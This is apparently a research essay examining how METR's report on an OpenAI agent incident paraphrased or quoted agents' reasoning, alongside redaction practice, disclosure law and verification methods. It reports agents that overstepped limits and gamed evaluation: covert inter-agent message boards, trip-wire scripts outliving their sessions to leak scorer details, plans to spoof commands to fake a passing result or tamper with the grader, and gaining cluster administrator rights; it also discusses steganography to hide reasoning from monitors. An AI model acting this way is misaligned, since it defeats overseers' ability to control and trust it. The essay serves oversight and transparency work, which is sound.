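| "Exposed creds, someone really ought to report. Not our task." | The agent thought reporting was right but left it to others |
| "Report exposed creds? Task doesn't mention it." | The agent might have reported them if its instructions had covered the case |

Nobody can recover the original wording from a paraphrase, because many different wordings could lead to the same paraphrase. Readers can compare the paraphrase with what the agent did next, but that tests METR's interpretation of the passage, not the agent's words. METR's interpretation may well be right, since the investigators had the surrounding text. Their paraphrases are also much easier to follow than raw lines such as "then emergency seeded approved C1".

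The comparisons below come from a close reading of METR's published text, not from the investigators. Someone with the original transcripts might be able to show that some of the comparisons are wrong.

### "We" and "I"

The agents call themselves "we" in the raw passages but nearly always "I" in the paraphrases. The table covers the 39 raw passages and 47 paraphrases counted earlier. It excludes the one passage that mixes the two, and it does not count the "MY" in "OH MY GOD!".

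| First-person words in the passage | Raw | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Only "we", "us" or "our" | 30 | 1 |
| Only "I", "me" or "my" | 0 | 38 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 39 | 47 |

Some of the same agents appear in both columns, so the investigators' choice of quotations can't explain much of the difference, even if they preferred passages with "we" because they were interested in how the agents cooperated. KAM1196A writes "We'll honor" in a raw passage and "I've succeeded!" in a paraphrase. PHASEONE[big] writes "We should build" in a raw passage, but in a paraphrase it chooses a name to distinguish "myself" from another agent. In the mixed passage, the agent's own words are "We must act", and a few words later the paraphrase has "I need to change it back".

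So whoever wrote the paraphrases probably changed the pronoun. In other cases they may have had to add one, since the agents often left out the subject, as in "Could communicate via cache names!" METR doesn't mention the change, and it doesn't say whether the investigators wrote the paraphrases themselves or used a model.

The change can obscure whether the agents saw themselves as a collective. METR describes them as wanting to help their "peers", and calls this altruism. An agent that thinks "I should help my peers" sees the others as separate and is being generous to them, while one that thinks "we need this" may see the group as having one interest, or may not distinguish itself much from other copies of the same model. "Altruism" accurately describes only the first agent, and training a model to be less generous to strangers might not help if it doesn't see the others as strangers.

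The raw "we" doesn't settle the question, though. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board, wrote "we can browse Artifactory API without auth" before it had contacted any other agent, so it probably meant only itself. In at least eight of the 30 passages, the agent contrasts "we" with other agents, as in "board helps others but we don't need". The agents also used "I" in messages to one another. PHASEONE[big], for example, told another agent "I_ALSO_STARTED" on a piece of work. The agents therefore seem to use "we" in their reasoning mostly out of habit, and an editor who replaces it with "I" will often get the meaning right.

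When an agent wrote "peers doing it. We should continue," "we" could have meant the agent itself or the whole group. Readers can see this ambiguity in the raw text but not in the paraphrases. Seeing it would matter most in the case of PHASEONE10841, which noticed how many agents were using the board and concluded, in METR's paraphrase, that "they are a collective!" The agent may have written "they", describing a group it had come across, or "we", counting itself as a member.

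### One snippet, two paraphrases

METR appears to have paraphrased one snippet twice. Some agents set up "trip-wires", scripts that would keep running after an agent had submitted its task and send information about the scorer to the message board. In describing the trip-wires, METR paraphrases one agent's reasons for setting them up, then gives a very similar passage as an example of altruism. METR doesn't say that the two passages come from the same snippet, but they present the ideas in the same order and appear next to the same raw quotation.

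| Account of the trip-wires | Examples of altruism |
|---|---|
| "This is helpful for our peers" | "This helps my peers" |
| `and gives them evidence if their <periodic check> sees it` | `giving them evidence <through their automated check>` |
| "I won't see it after I exit" | "I won't see the evidence after I exit" |
| "but It would be altruistic" | "but it's altruistic to do it" |
| "I'll set up a background script that watches" | Missing |
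| `and <sends a message, with a distinct message for me>` | Missing |

If this is one snippet, the pronoun before "peers" depends on the paraphrase, not the agent. The certainty changes too. In the account of the trip-wires, the evidence reaches the other agents only if their check detects it, but in the altruism example they get it without that condition. "It would be altruistic" also suggests the agent is still considering the idea, while "it's altruistic to do it" is closer to a reason for a decision.

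METR's guesses about the check also differ slightly, with one phrase calling it periodic and the other automated. A periodic check can miss something that happens between two rounds, and an automated check may or may not be periodic. METR marks both phrases as uncertain, but a reader who sees only one won't know that METR also considered the other.

The altruism example also omits the script and the "distinct message for me", which makes the agent look slightly more selfless than it does in the longer version. An agent that arranges a message for itself might hope to gain something, even if it expects to have stopped running by then, though the phrase might only mean that the agent wanted its own message to be recognizable.

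None of these differences is large, and METR had no obvious reason to introduce them on purpose. They give a rough idea of how much of a paraphrase comes from the editor. By contrast, METR also prints two versions of a paraphrase about a successful test of a spoofed command, and they are identical except that one adds `<rather than sleeping>`. METR probably copied and expanded that paraphrase, but reworded the trip-wire passage from scratch.

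### Tone and vocabulary

In five paraphrases, METR replaces an outburst with "[Excitement]". The raw passages contain "OH MY GOD!", "BOOM!", "Whoa!" and "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!", which differ in strength and to some extent in kind. An editor also has to decide whether an outburst expresses excitement at all. "Whoa" begins two raw passages about welcome discoveries, but it also begins the mixed passage, in which an agent finds that someone has changed a shared file. METR presents that passage as an example of frustration.

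The paraphrase "[Excitement]" is a stronger claim than the quotation "OH MY GOD!" because it interprets an outburst as a particular state of mind. A label such as "[exclamation]" would have hidden the wording just as well without interpreting it.

Unusual words can be evidence too. On finding the message board, one agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents". "Covert" suggests that the agent thought the channel was hidden from somebody, which is relevant to whether the agents were concealing their actions. Another agent's reaction appears only in paraphrase, as "I've discovered a communication channel!", so readers can't tell whether that agent used a similarly revealing word.

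A paraphrase can also contain words the agent never used. The table lists four words that matter to METR's conclusions and appear in its paraphrases, but not in any of its 39 raw passages.

| Word in a paraphrase | Number of paraphrased snippets | Other evidence about whose word it is |
|---|---|---|
| "ethical" | 3 | OpenAI's blog post quotes an agent that wrote "clearly unethical" |
| "altruistic" | 2 | METR uses "altruism" in its own narration |
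| "unsanctioned" | 1 | METR's usual word for the message board |
| "abusing" | 1 | METR also writes that agents abused the package repository |

The agents probably used the word "ethical" or something close to it, since OpenAI published an example separately. "Unsanctioned" may well be METR's word, but if the agent wrote "unauthorized", the meaning is nearly the same. It is harder to judge "abusing", which appears in the paraphrase of an agent that found other agents "abusing properties to make a bulletin board" on 26 June. If the agent used that word, it recognized early on that this was not what the system was for, although programmers also say "abuse" admiringly of a clever trick. If METR chose the word, the agent may not have recognized this.

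Outsiders can check the substance of a few paraphrases. METR paraphrases one agent as vetoing an email to a dataset's owner because of "social engineering". This matches a direct quote from the agent that had asked for permission, which noted that the email "crosses social-engineering boundary". In another paraphrase, an agent plans to create a directory called "zzINBOX2361", but the directory it created was "zzINBOX23619E". The agent may have shortened the name or the editor may have miscopied it, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the account of what happened. These checks suggest that METR paraphrased carefully, though they cover actions and stated reasons much better than tone or certainty.

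### Where METR admits doubt

METR's main safeguard is to put guesses in angle brackets. Twenty of the 47 paraphrases have these brackets in at least one published version. Three replace a whole stretch of text with `<unknown>`. A few other bracketed phrases, such as `<this infrastructure>`, look more like deliberate vagueness than doubt, but METR doesn't distinguish between the two.

The brackets can change how much a passage proves. METR describes one agent that found it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and held back for ethical reasons. In the paraphrase, doing so `<which isn't part of this task>` would pose "huge ethical risks". Because the part about the task is in angle brackets, the passage is decent evidence that the agent hesitated but weak evidence that it knew the action was out of scope. Other passages are better evidence that it knew, especially the raw line about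 the user authorizing only the target server.

METR says in a footnote that it may have misunderstood an agent's whole plan. The agent, KAM1196A, had found a way to intercept a command and replace it with another. In METR's paraphrase, the agent hopes to pass its task by intercepting what appears to be its own submission and making it return the right answer. METR warns that the agent may instead have wanted to intercept commands from the scorer, which would be interfering with the grader rather than faking its own work. About 26 of the paraphrase's 47 words are in angle brackets, so METR is open about how little it understood. But a reader who knows the software well might have identified the plan from the agent's own words, which METR could not print.

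METR was more cautious still with the snippet it left out altogether, on the ground that a paraphrase would give "a false sense of precision". Some of the snippets it did quote show why this is a real danger. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." An editor could reasonably paraphrase that in either of two ways:

- {Our reasoning may not be logged, but our actions are.}
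- {Is our reasoning logged? Yes, it is in the transcript.}

These two paraphrases are invented, and they have nearly opposite meanings. METR seems to favor something like the first, since it wonders why agents thought the scorer would not look at their reasoning. METR quoted the line, so readers can disagree with its interpretation.

Angle brackets can mark only the doubts an editor has. If the investigators had paraphrased a passage containing "PHASEONE" while they still thought this agent's name referred to a project phase, they might have written {the first phase of the project} without angle brackets, and no outside reader could have corrected them. A verbatim quotation would have kept the name, so a reader who later learned what it meant could have corrected the mistake.

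### Text that others can search

Other people can also search, count and classify raw text in ways that the investigators didn't think of or had no time for. The pronoun count above is a small example. If METR had published only paraphrases, a reader counting pronouns would have wrongly concluded that the agents said "I".

Paraphrasing can also remove telltale phrases. Korbak and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models often reveal misbehavior in their reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". A researcher could search published excerpts for these phrases, or use the excerpts to test a monitor, a program that reads reasoning and flags signs of trouble. If an editor turned "Let's hack" into {I will look for another way to get the answer}, the summary would be accurate enough, but the researcher couldn't use it for the search or the test.

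Exact wording also makes some errors easy to catch. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) required a monitor to support each accusation with evidence from the model's reasoning or answer, and kept a report only if the quoted evidence exactly matched the original text. A program can check for an exact match instantly, so OpenAI could easily check METR's raw quotations against its logs. To check a paraphrase, someone has to read both texts and decide whether they mean the same thing.

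Paraphrase also hides how readable the original was. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, or whether a human can read and follow a model's reasoning, as an early warning that monitoring is becoming harder. METR's paraphrases are in ordinary English, so someone who read only those would probably rate the agents' reasoning as perfectly legible, but the investigators found the originals much harder to read.

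Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in how well its GPT-6 Astra model can be monitored through its chain of thought, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported related difficulties with their newest models. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score, among other measures, but point out that outsiders can't reproduce such scores without the reasoning itself. Incident reports contain far too few raw excerpts to replace that access, but they are still one of the only places where the public can see what an unreleased model's reasoning looks like.

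Without the limit, the other 47 passages could also have been printed verbatim, adding about 1,000 words if they matched the average length of the 39 raw passages. That isn't enough to train a classifier, but it would have more than doubled the raw material for anyone studying the agents' language.

### Experiments on reworded reasoning

Researchers have often paraphrased models' reasoning, usually to check whether a model was hiding information in its word choice. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), models used several schemes to conceal messages in ordinary-looking text, and a second model then rewrote the text to remove them. Some schemes hid several bits in each answer (one bit is enough for a yes or no). Paraphrasing, which the paper calls "an efficient way of removing information", almost always reduced this to under two bits. It had little effect on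 performance on math word problems but lowered scores by 8% on a benchmark of more open-ended requests.

The best-known early test on reasoning is in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues. It worked like this:

1. They took a model's reasoning on a question and paraphrased the beginning of it.
2. The model continued from the paraphrased text and gave an answer.
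3. They recorded how often this matched the original answer, then repeated the test with more of the reasoning paraphrased.

If the model had been relying on a code in its exact words, a partial paraphrase would have broken the code and forced the model to start again, so the matches should have stayed flat or fallen as the paraphrased part grew. On most tasks they rose smoothly instead, presumably because the model had more of the reasoning to work from. Two sets of questions were slight exceptions, but the researchers concluded that any hidden code contributed little to the model's accuracy.

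Results are similar for newer models. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning did not worsen its performance. In *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), researchers removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked the same model to work it out from what was left. Accuracy with paraphrased reasoning stayed within about 1% of accuracy with the original. With no reasoning at all, it fell by 20 to 33 points on a set of difficult science questions and by 28 to 43 points on a set of math problems.

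These results suggest that a competent rewording usually keeps the steps of an argument, so METR's paraphrase {Trying to get generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community} is probably a fair account of the agent's general point. But on a math problem, a paraphrase has kept what matters if it leads to the same answer. Readers of an incident report want to know what the agent knew, how sure it was and whom it meant by "we", and a paraphrase can change all of these without changing what the agent does next.

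*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) identifies a related problem with using paraphrase to test for hidden signals. The paraphraser is supposed to keep the meaning and destroy any signal, which is impossible if the model has hidden the signal in the meaning. An editor of an incident report similarly has to separate sense from style. The editor can supply a missing article or expand an abbreviation without changing the sense, but replacing "covert" or "sanitized" loses part of what the agent meant.

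Less research covers human readers, and not all of it favors raw text. In the user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in models' reasoning complained that it was too long, repetitive and badly organized, and some wanted a summary. They had trouble following a model that corrected itself or jumped between ideas. But they disagreed about which steps to look at. Some started with the plan, and others with the key assumptions or signs that the model was struggling. Anyone who summarizes for such readers has to choose one of these priorities for all of them.

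Automatic summaries can lose much more than a careful paraphrase does. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the reasoning of some Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries shown to users, and that one summary of a math solution covered only the formatting of the answer.

None of these studies measures how paraphrase affects an incident report, and no published experiment appears to compare readers or monitors given raw reasoning with others given a paraphrase. A small experiment would be easy to run without secret material. Researchers could paraphrase METR's 39 published raw passages using METR's notation, show the originals to one group and the paraphrases to another, and ask both groups how sure they are that each agent knew it was breaking a rule or meant to deceive someone. If the groups gave similar answers, the limit of thirty snippets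 would look much less harmful.

### What each form lets a reader check

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best guide is what a reader could in principle verify. The table shows this for four claims that incident reports often make about an agent. It assumes the record is sound and leaves aside faithfulness, which is a problem for all three forms.

| Claim | Raw text | Marked paraphrase | Unmarked narration |
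|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knew it was out of scope | Whether it stated the limit, and how firmly | That the editor found such a statement in a particular passage, and whether the editor was unsure of it | Only whether the action really was out of scope, if the instructions are public |
| It intended to deceive | Whom it planned to mislead, what it knew to be true, and words such as "fake" | The outline of the plan, with no way to tell whether the incriminating words are the agent's | Only whether its actions were misleading |
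| It was excited | The outburst and its strength, though not whether the model felt anything | That the editor interpreted something as excitement | Nothing |
| It suspected a test | Whether it mentioned a test or an evaluator, and whether it was guessing or sure | That the subject came up, with a degree of certainty that may be the editor's | Nothing, unless its behavior changed in a way the report describes |

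## How outsiders can trust reasoning they cannot read

Someone who has only a paraphrase has to trust the people who read the original. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident opens with a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" meant to make that easier. In it, the investigators vouch that OpenAI made no cuts important to their conclusions except those disclosed in the report.

### The redaction summary statement

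The sentence is carefully worded, and each part of it limits what the investigators are vouching for.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Except where explicitly noted in this report" | Whether the cuts that the report does note were important |
| "OpenAI redacted no additional information" | What the investigators chose to leave out, and what they never received |
| "that was important to our conclusions" | Unmarked cuts that they considered unimportant, and cuts that matter only to someone asking a different question |

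A hurried reader will probably take the sentence to mean that OpenAI removed nothing important, but the investigators claimed less than that. For example, the context OpenAI removed about the research model's training could be very important, and the statement could still be true.

The invented server run illustrates the last part. Suppose investigators had concluded only that the agent deleted a file without permission. The tool call alone proves that, so they could truthfully have written the same sentence even if the company had cut "I was told tmp only" from their report. Readers would then have lost the best evidence of whether the agent knowingly broke the rule. METR's report is unlikely to have a gap that large, because its scope included the agents' reasoning. But its scope did not include the training behind the behavior, so a cut that mattered only to that subject would not have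 affected the statement.

The statement is most useful as a deterrent. METR says it is meant to tell readers whether OpenAI cut anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. If OpenAI had, the investigators would have had to write something like "OpenAI redacted information that was important to our conclusions", and that would have changed how people read the report. The investigators' right to describe the terms of their work presumably covers such a sentence, so OpenAI could remove an important fact but probably could not hide that it had done so.

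This works only if the investigators are willing to write the unfavorable version. METR, whose work depends on good relationships with AI companies, admits that its worry about discouraging future invitations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It doesn't say which ones, and they could range from softening an adjective to giving up an argument over a cut. Deciding whether a cut was "important to our conclusions" is also a judgment call. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but one or two examples would have helped readers decide how much to allow for it.

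METR has made a slightly stronger claim before. Sato, who works there, listed the redactions from an earlier METR report, apparently the one on OpenAI's GPT-5. They included "some longer reasoning trace extracts", and Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. In 2026 METR vouched only for its conclusions and acknowledged editing the tone after feedback from OpenAI. Sato also thought it reasonable for a company to review a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. That is fair for a report on a new model, but an investigation of a real attack is much closer to formal oversight.

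### Letting the outsider judge the cuts

METR had a stronger position when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own unauthorized actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the reports and made its own cuts, but METR saw the uncut text and commented publicly on what was missing. The arrangement began when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with METR's review.

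METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked four questions about the redactions:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
- Does any of the missing material bear on a disagreement between METR and Anthropic?

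METR found that Anthropic's redactions were small, all marked where they occurred, and justified on balance. Readers could not have verified this themselves. METR also got Anthropic to disclose a little more. It recommended summarizing some redacted evidence about how much Claude Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model, and the final report at least told readers that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in training compute.

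METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, examines in more detail the reasons Anthropic gave for its five cuts. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR accepted this overall, but noted that one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

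These complaints are minor, but readers of the Hugging Face report would have benefited from the same treatment. METR doesn't say in each case whether it agreed with OpenAI's "IP" label. It could have done so without revealing anything more, for example by writing "we agree that this figure is commercially sensitive".

A review of redactions can't show whether the developer chose fairly what to include in the report. METR says that Anthropic also told it things in private that did not appear in the risk report, and that METR did not assess whether they should have been included. A developer that wanted to hide an awkward line of reasoning could leave it out of the first draft, and there would be no redaction to review.

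METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said another Anthropic report did not give adequate evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. On the page introducing the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR (2026) promises a further review if Anthropic changes the public report in ways that materially affect METR's opinion. But in all these cases METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. The arrangement would face a harder test if METR thought a model was dangerous and the evidence was in the redacted passages.

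### Invited or compelled

Several readers of the Hugging Face report argued against calling it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, could cut the text, supplied the computing credits, and could decline to invite METR next time. These critics mostly blamed OpenAI, not the investigators. They wanted investigators to have full access and control over their own report, and some wanted a law to require this for serious incidents. One thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when OpenAI limited the scope, because OpenAI had already announced the investigation and a withdrawal would have embarrassed it.

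METR argues that the investigation "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own inquiry, and its staff made time to answer questions. If the investigation had publicly humiliated OpenAI, the next developer might have chosen to investigate without outsiders.

Events in August give METR's argument some support. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because the full set would take too long to assemble. After a sampling test on their second visit, the investigators warned in their next draft that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then offered a nearly complete set. Being able to publish a specific, embarrassing limitation seems to have given METR some leverage, though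 this sequence doesn't prove that the draft changed OpenAI's mind. METR's position was still weak, since OpenAI could have stopped after the second visit.

METR's own standard for such work is much higher. In July, before its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR asked for.

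| METR's proposal in July | What the investigators got in August |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts, but no access to the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
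| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behavior | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

The proposal also allowed for quicker, narrower investigations that would give the public the basic facts, and the August report is best understood as one.

METR was probably right to accept the terms. No law seems to have required OpenAI to show outsiders its transcripts, and if METR had refused, the public would have seen only the parts of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI selected. But the critics are right that relying on invitations is a poor long-term system. A developer can decline to invite anyone, as Google apparently did after its model's intrusions, and OpenAI's good precedent doesn't help readers learn how Google's model reasoned.

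Whether a developer must give outsiders access to its logs is also a separate question from who controls the text. A law could force the developer to open its logs and still let it protect real secrets, provided that someone else judged what was secret.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), has the most explicit rules on redaction. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and any developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a report. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

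These rules are stricter than the terms METR worked under, which let OpenAI remove anything that was not already public. "Trade secrets" is also a narrower category than "IP". But Martinez (2025) notes that a developer might claim that state or federal law requires it to remove other companies' secrets, and that it is unclear what justification would be enough or how much the developer could then cut. This weakness could matter a lot if similar rules ever applied to incident transcripts, which are full of other companies' information.

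The redaction rules in California's SB 53 at present cover only the documents the law requires developers to publish, which do not include voluntary accounts of incidents. Developers instead report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and it is exempt from the state's public records law.

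Most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would count. The agents planned to deceive a scorer during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking.

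New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly separate what the public can read from what goes to an authority.

| Rule | Public documents | Confidential incident filing | Does it reach reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports, with justified redactions | Short description to a state office | No specific requirement |
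| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | Report to the state within 72 hours | No specific requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed | Chain of events and causes to the EU's AI Office | Possibly, but not for the public |

The EU Code comes closest. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to describe, as far as they can, the model outputs that led to a serious incident, and a chain of thought could reasonably count as an output. They also agree to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can include records of whole runs, and if those records contain the reasoning, officials will see some that the company did not pick. But the samples come from evaluations of a model's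 risks, not from incidents, and the public gets only a summary.

None of the three rules gives the public a right to read the reasoning behind an incident. They could still help indirectly, because an official who has received even a brief filing knows there is something to ask about.

### The cockpit voice recorder

American aviation law handles a similar problem very differently. Airliners record what pilots say in the cockpit, and after a crash the recording may be the best evidence of what they were thinking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, cannot by law release the recording, but it must publish any part of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. This protects the crew's privacy by letting the public read their words without hearing the voices of people who may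 be about to die.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI did nearly the reverse for much of the reasoning, publishing the sense and withholding the words.

An NTSB specialist leads the group that prepares the transcript. The other members typically come from the aviation regulator, the airline, the pilots' union and the manufacturers. They listen to the recording together and try to agree on what was said. Most of them represent someone who could get the blame, but their interests conflict, so a pilots' representative can object if the manufacturer's representative hears a pilot error that isn't there. The NTSB, not these parties, decides what to publish. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the only interested party with the transcripts. It could have been useful for Hugging Face, the victim, to have them too.

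The transcript's marks vary a little between NTSB reports, but a typical set compares with METR's like this:

| Problem | Cockpit transcript | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| A word that nobody can make out | `*` | `<unknown>` |
| A doubtful word | `(word)` | `<word>`, in paraphrases only |
| A word that isn't relevant to the flight | `@` | Three dots, which can also mark other cuts |
| An expletive | `#` | No special mark |
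| An editor's addition | `[word]` | `[word]`, which can also hide a secret |
| A pause | Three dots | Not applicable |
| A reworded passage | No mark | `{passage}` |

The NTSB group may leave out a private conversation or note that it took place, but it doesn't ordinarily polish the pilots' remarks about the flight. It can also mark irrelevant words differently from inaudible ones, whereas METR's readers can't tell why an ellipsis is there. METR could easily do the same by using one mark for cuts that OpenAI required and another for cuts made for brevity.

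The comparison has limits. The NTSB can take possession of the recorder, while METR had to ask OpenAI for data. Many cockpit recorders keep only the last two hours, so a few people can listen to everything and fairly easily check the choice of what to publish. Nobody could read all 1,300 of METR's transcripts in the time available. A model's reasoning may also reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a pilot's remarks rarely help a rival build a better aircraft. A rule requiring developers to publish every relevant word would need an exception for reasoning that reveals training methods, and someone other than the developer to apply it.

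### Proving that nobody changed the text

Without any new law, investigators could make their reports easier to trust by using hashes, random samples and second readers. No published incident report seems to have used any of them to support its quotations or paraphrases.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter almost certainly gives a different one. A developer can therefore publish the code while keeping the text secret. If the developer later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the code and see whether the text has changed.

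A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26. It starts with a total of zero and, for each letter in turn, multiplies the total by 7 and adds the letter's number. The result is the last three digits of the final total. Suppose the company with the invented server uses this method on the last word of "I was told tmp only", then later releases a version that ends in "also", which would suggest that the agent could use other folders besides the temporary one.

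| Word | Running total | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ONLY | 15, 119, 845, 5,940 | 940 |
| ALSO | 1, 19, 152, 1,079 | 079 |

If the company had published 940 at the start, readers would know that the released text was not the original. The toy hash function has only 1,000 possible codes, so the company could soon find another word that gives 940. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody is known to have found two texts that share a code.

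Short texts need extra protection because a reader who suspected that the secret word was "only" or "also" could calculate both codes and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before calculating the code, and keeping the string secret until it releases the text.

With a little more work, a developer can prove that a single passage is genuine without releasing the rest of the transcript. For the three rows of the server run, it would go like this:

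1. The company adds a different random string to each row and calculates a code for each row.
2. It joins the three codes, calculates a final code from them, and publishes only the final code.
3. Later it releases row 2 and its random string, together with the codes for rows 1 and 3.
4. A reader calculates the code for row 2, joins it with the other two, and checks the result against the published final code.

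If the codes match, row 2 is the original text and belongs between two other rows, which remain secret. OpenAI could have done this for METR's thirty snippets, as long as it calculated the codes for passages small enough to publish whole. It could also have published codes for the originals of the 47 paraphrases. If it released those originals in, say, five years, when rivals had lost interest in the model, readers could check the paraphrases against them and use the codes to confirm that nobody had changed the originals since.

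For now, readers have to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. A hash could replace part of that assurance, but it can only reveal changes made after someone calculated it. If an agent falsifies a tool call before the system saves it, the hash will match the false version.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages much, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI's systems had calculated a hash of the board every hour and stored it somewhere the agents couldn't reach, investigators could have checked whether the older messages had changed.

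A hash also doesn't show whether the developer chose the passages fairly. A developer could publish a hash for every transcript, release only the thirty most flattering passages, and still pass every check.

### Random samples and second readers

Random sampling deals with that problem. METR used it to test whether it had the right transcripts, with good results, but METR chose the thirty published snippets by importance. That was sensible, because a random passage from a transcript millions of tokens long will usually be dull. A better method would be to sample agents at random and print what each wrote at the same point, such as just before it joined the attack.

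Even a small sample would tell readers something about frequency. If a behavior occurs in a share p of the agents, the chance that n randomly chosen agents all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding no examples:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of thirty randomly chosen agents shows a behavior, readers can be fairly sure that fewer than about 10% of all the agents do. For ten agents, the limit is about 26%. So if METR had printed the reasoning of ten randomly chosen agents just before they joined the attack, and none had mentioned helping its peers, readers could have been fairly sure that fewer than about a quarter of all the agents mentioned it at that point. METR could still have used the other twenty snippets for important passages.

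The developer must not be able to influence which transcripts the report prints. The investigators could number the transcripts, publish a hash of the list, and then pick from it using a number that nobody controls, such as the result of the next national lottery. If the developer blocked a passage, the report would have to show a blank in its place. Otherwise the developer could keep rejecting passages until it liked the sample.

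The most useful check on a paraphrase is to have someone who didn't write it compare it with the original. This second reader could note whether the paraphrase changed who "we" referred to, how certain the agent sounded, or a word such as "covert". For a stricter check, the second reader could paraphrase the original without seeing the first paraphrase. Either method would probably have caught the differences between METR's two versions of the trip-wire passage. At ten minutes each, comparing all 47 paraphrases would take about eight hours, which is a lot during a six-day investigation but not impossible. The three investigators could have checked one another's paraphrases.

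METR made a comparable check on its timestamps, which were estimates of when the agents acted. It asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found its estimates were accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. It doesn't describe any such check on its paraphrases.

A second reader would not catch a mistake that both readers made, such as the investigators' early misreading of "PHASEONE". A second reader from OpenAI might have read it correctly, but would also have had a stake in how the agents sounded. The best choice would probably be an outsider who knows the software, has signed the same confidentiality terms, and can publish one sentence saying how many paraphrases needed changing.
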